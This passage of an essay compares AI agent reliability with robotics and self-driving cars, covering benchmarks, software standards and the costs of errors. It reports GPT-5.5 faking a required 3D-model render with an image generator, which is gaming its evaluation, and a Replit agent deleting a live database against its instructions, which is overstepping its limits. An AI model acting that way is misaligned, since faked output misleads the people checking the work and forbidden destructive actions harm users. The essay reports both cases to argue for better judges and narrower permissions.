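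Automatic judges are not yet a good substitute for people on this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in real applications and tuned it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model but faked it with an image generator. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. An agent trained against a judge that misses such fakes could learn to produce more of them.

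The index also leaves out much of what makes work unpredictable, including many vague requests and unpredictable people. Its builders excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and checked that every brief contained enough information to finish the job. A direct test of how structure affects agents would give them the same project twice, once with the tidy brief and once with the client's original messages.

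A job can still be hard for AI agents when its files are tidy. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval, which supplied only the necessary files, and 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which agents have to search through irrelevant files. The Remote Labor Index also supplied only the necessary files, yet the best score on it was 4%. Brand and Burnham attribute this low score partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's weakness with images, sound and video.

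The length of a project doesn't explain the failures either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. If agents failed mainly through small independent errors at each step, as in the example of the robot tidying 14 toys, they should have done worse on longer projects. Instead, they lacked particular skills, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

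All these scores are averages. An agent that completed all 240 projects could still fail about once in 100, so the index cannot measure reliability much above 99%. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance argued that self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of AI mainly because benchmarks reward good average performance, whereas driving and many other jobs require more than that.

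Results from inside a workplace are less encouraging than the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The index uses a different standard, a client's acceptance of one finished project, so the two results are compatible.

### Order that people built and maintain

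Software is already orderly because people standardized it for reasons unrelated to AI agents. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. An international standard from 1988 removes the ambiguity by putting the year first, then the month, then the day. Other standards specify how computers store letters, query databases and send web pages. Committees and companies agreed on these over decades so that programs by different people could work together. As with shipping pallets, thousands of organizations shared the cost, and agents now benefit without adding to it.

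This order also needs upkeep, because security certificates expire and an update to one program can break others that depend on it. An agent working with well-maintained software has something close to a well-run warehouse, but if programmers stopped maintaining the software years ago, its environment is closer to a cluttered home. The table compares two imaginary but typical cases.

| | Code repository with good tests | Old company intranet |
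|---|---|---|
| Available operations | Documented commands | Screens with labels such as "Code 7" |
| Practice copy | Takes minutes to make | None, because the system shares a database with payroll |
| Checking the result | Automatic tests | An employee notices an error on payday |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the previous version | Ask the finance department to correct it by hand |
| Unwritten rules | Few, and reviewers catch most breaches | Many, such as entering part-time workers' leave twice |

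An agent that books leave on this intranet may complete every step correctly and still cause someone to lose a day's pay, because the rule about part-time workers may exist only in one administrator's memory. The agent couldn't work out the rule through general skill, though a good agent might think to ask.

Agents already do very well in well-kept repositories. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Rails, a website framework with strong conventions about where each piece of code belongs. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), with a median time of 5.4 minutes. Its failures were also fairly consistent, since three of the five were on the one task it never completed. The same model scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. Structure probably explains part of the difference, but the Rails tasks were also much shorter and needed no animation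 or 3D design.

A company can restructure its intranet by building a test copy, writing down the unwritten rules and adding an API. Each company has to pay for this work separately, as it would for redesigning a warehouse. But if thousands of companies use the same commercial payroll program, its maker can add an operation once and supply it to all of them. Agents will therefore probably get this kind of structure sooner in widely used products than in systems that one company built for itself.

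### Cheap errors and expensive ones

Agents may not need structured environments as much as robots do, because many software errors do little harm. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programming assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person can review their work before it takes effect. Large technology companies also profit greatly from programs with many known bugs.

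By June 2026, Karpathy sounded much more enthusiastic than in the interview eight months earlier. In a post that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". The examples were mostly things like dashboards, explanations and single-use apps. If such a dashboard is faulty, its owner can throw it away and ask for another. The two remarks are consistent, because the earlier caution was about software that other people depend on, where Karpathy thought the possible harm "almost unbounded".

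Tolerance for errors helps less when automation is valuable because nobody has to check the work. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices to enter. Entering each one by hand takes three minutes, or 500 hours in total. If an agent enters them with 99% accuracy but a person has to spend two minutes checking each one, the company saves about 167 hours. If the agent is reliable enough that nobody needs to check, the company saves all 500. Two-thirds of the possible savings therefore depend on eliminating the 1% of entries that are wrong, or at least on knowing which ones they are.

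Tolerance also helps less when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent handles a million transactions, making a $5 mistake in 1% of them and a $100,000 mistake in one of every 100,000. The small mistakes cost $50,000 in total, and the ten large ones cost $1 million. Eliminating every small mistake would reduce the failure rate by 99.9% but the losses by only about 5%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score, where good average behaviour could hide a rare disaster.

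Ordinary software has had such disasters without any AI. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. Old code on that server began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Software acts so fast that it can do enormous damage before anyone intervenes. High volume also makes rare errors frequent. Patel estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, but an agent that writes code around the clock would do seven years' worth of human work in much less time.

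Good engineering, such as backups, spending limits and gradual releases, can limit the damage from errors without making them rarer. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a programming agent at the company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. An account without permission to delete anything would have prevented this regardless of whether the agent followed its instructions. Refunds and code changes are fairly easy to reverse, unlike an email that reveals a customer's medical history.

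The clearest difference between cars and most software is that cars can physically hurt people. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that automotive AI had played a part in at least 25 deaths in the United States since 2016. An agent that drafts reports can be wrong far more often than a car and still be worth using. This isn't true of an agent that controls hospital prescriptions or a power grid, because its mistakes can also hurt people.

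### What robotics can predict about agents

Drawing on experience with robots, forecasters can ask who controls an agent's surroundings, whether the agent can practise on a faithful copy of them, how soon someone will notice an error, and whether anyone can undo it. By these criteria, agents should become dependable in code repositories well before they do on old intranets or in negotiations with strangers. If they turned out equally dependable in all three, the importance of a structured environment would be in doubt.

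Robotics also gives reason to distrust demonstrations. A video of an agent completing a refund is weak evidence that a shop can leave the agent unattended, just as the 2014 Waymo ride was weak evidence that robotaxis were about to arrive. Karpathy remarked that robotaxi companies have moved people out of sight, into remote-assistance centres, rather than fully removing the driver. An agent service that looks automatic may likewise depend on staff to handle difficult cases, and if it does, its costs will rise with every customer.

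Simultaneous failures are a danger for software agents too. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model. If a widely used payroll program changes its approval screen, all of those agents could get stuck and ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did during San Francisco's blackout.

The timeline for self-driving cars does not carry over to software agents. Cars took decades to get from demonstrations to paying passengers, but developers can test software agents in thousands of copies at once and replace them all overnight. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so a forecast based on the pace of self-driving cars would have been badly wrong about that work. The rise is little evidence of how long the later nines of reliability will take, because an index of 240 projects is too small to measure such low failure rates.
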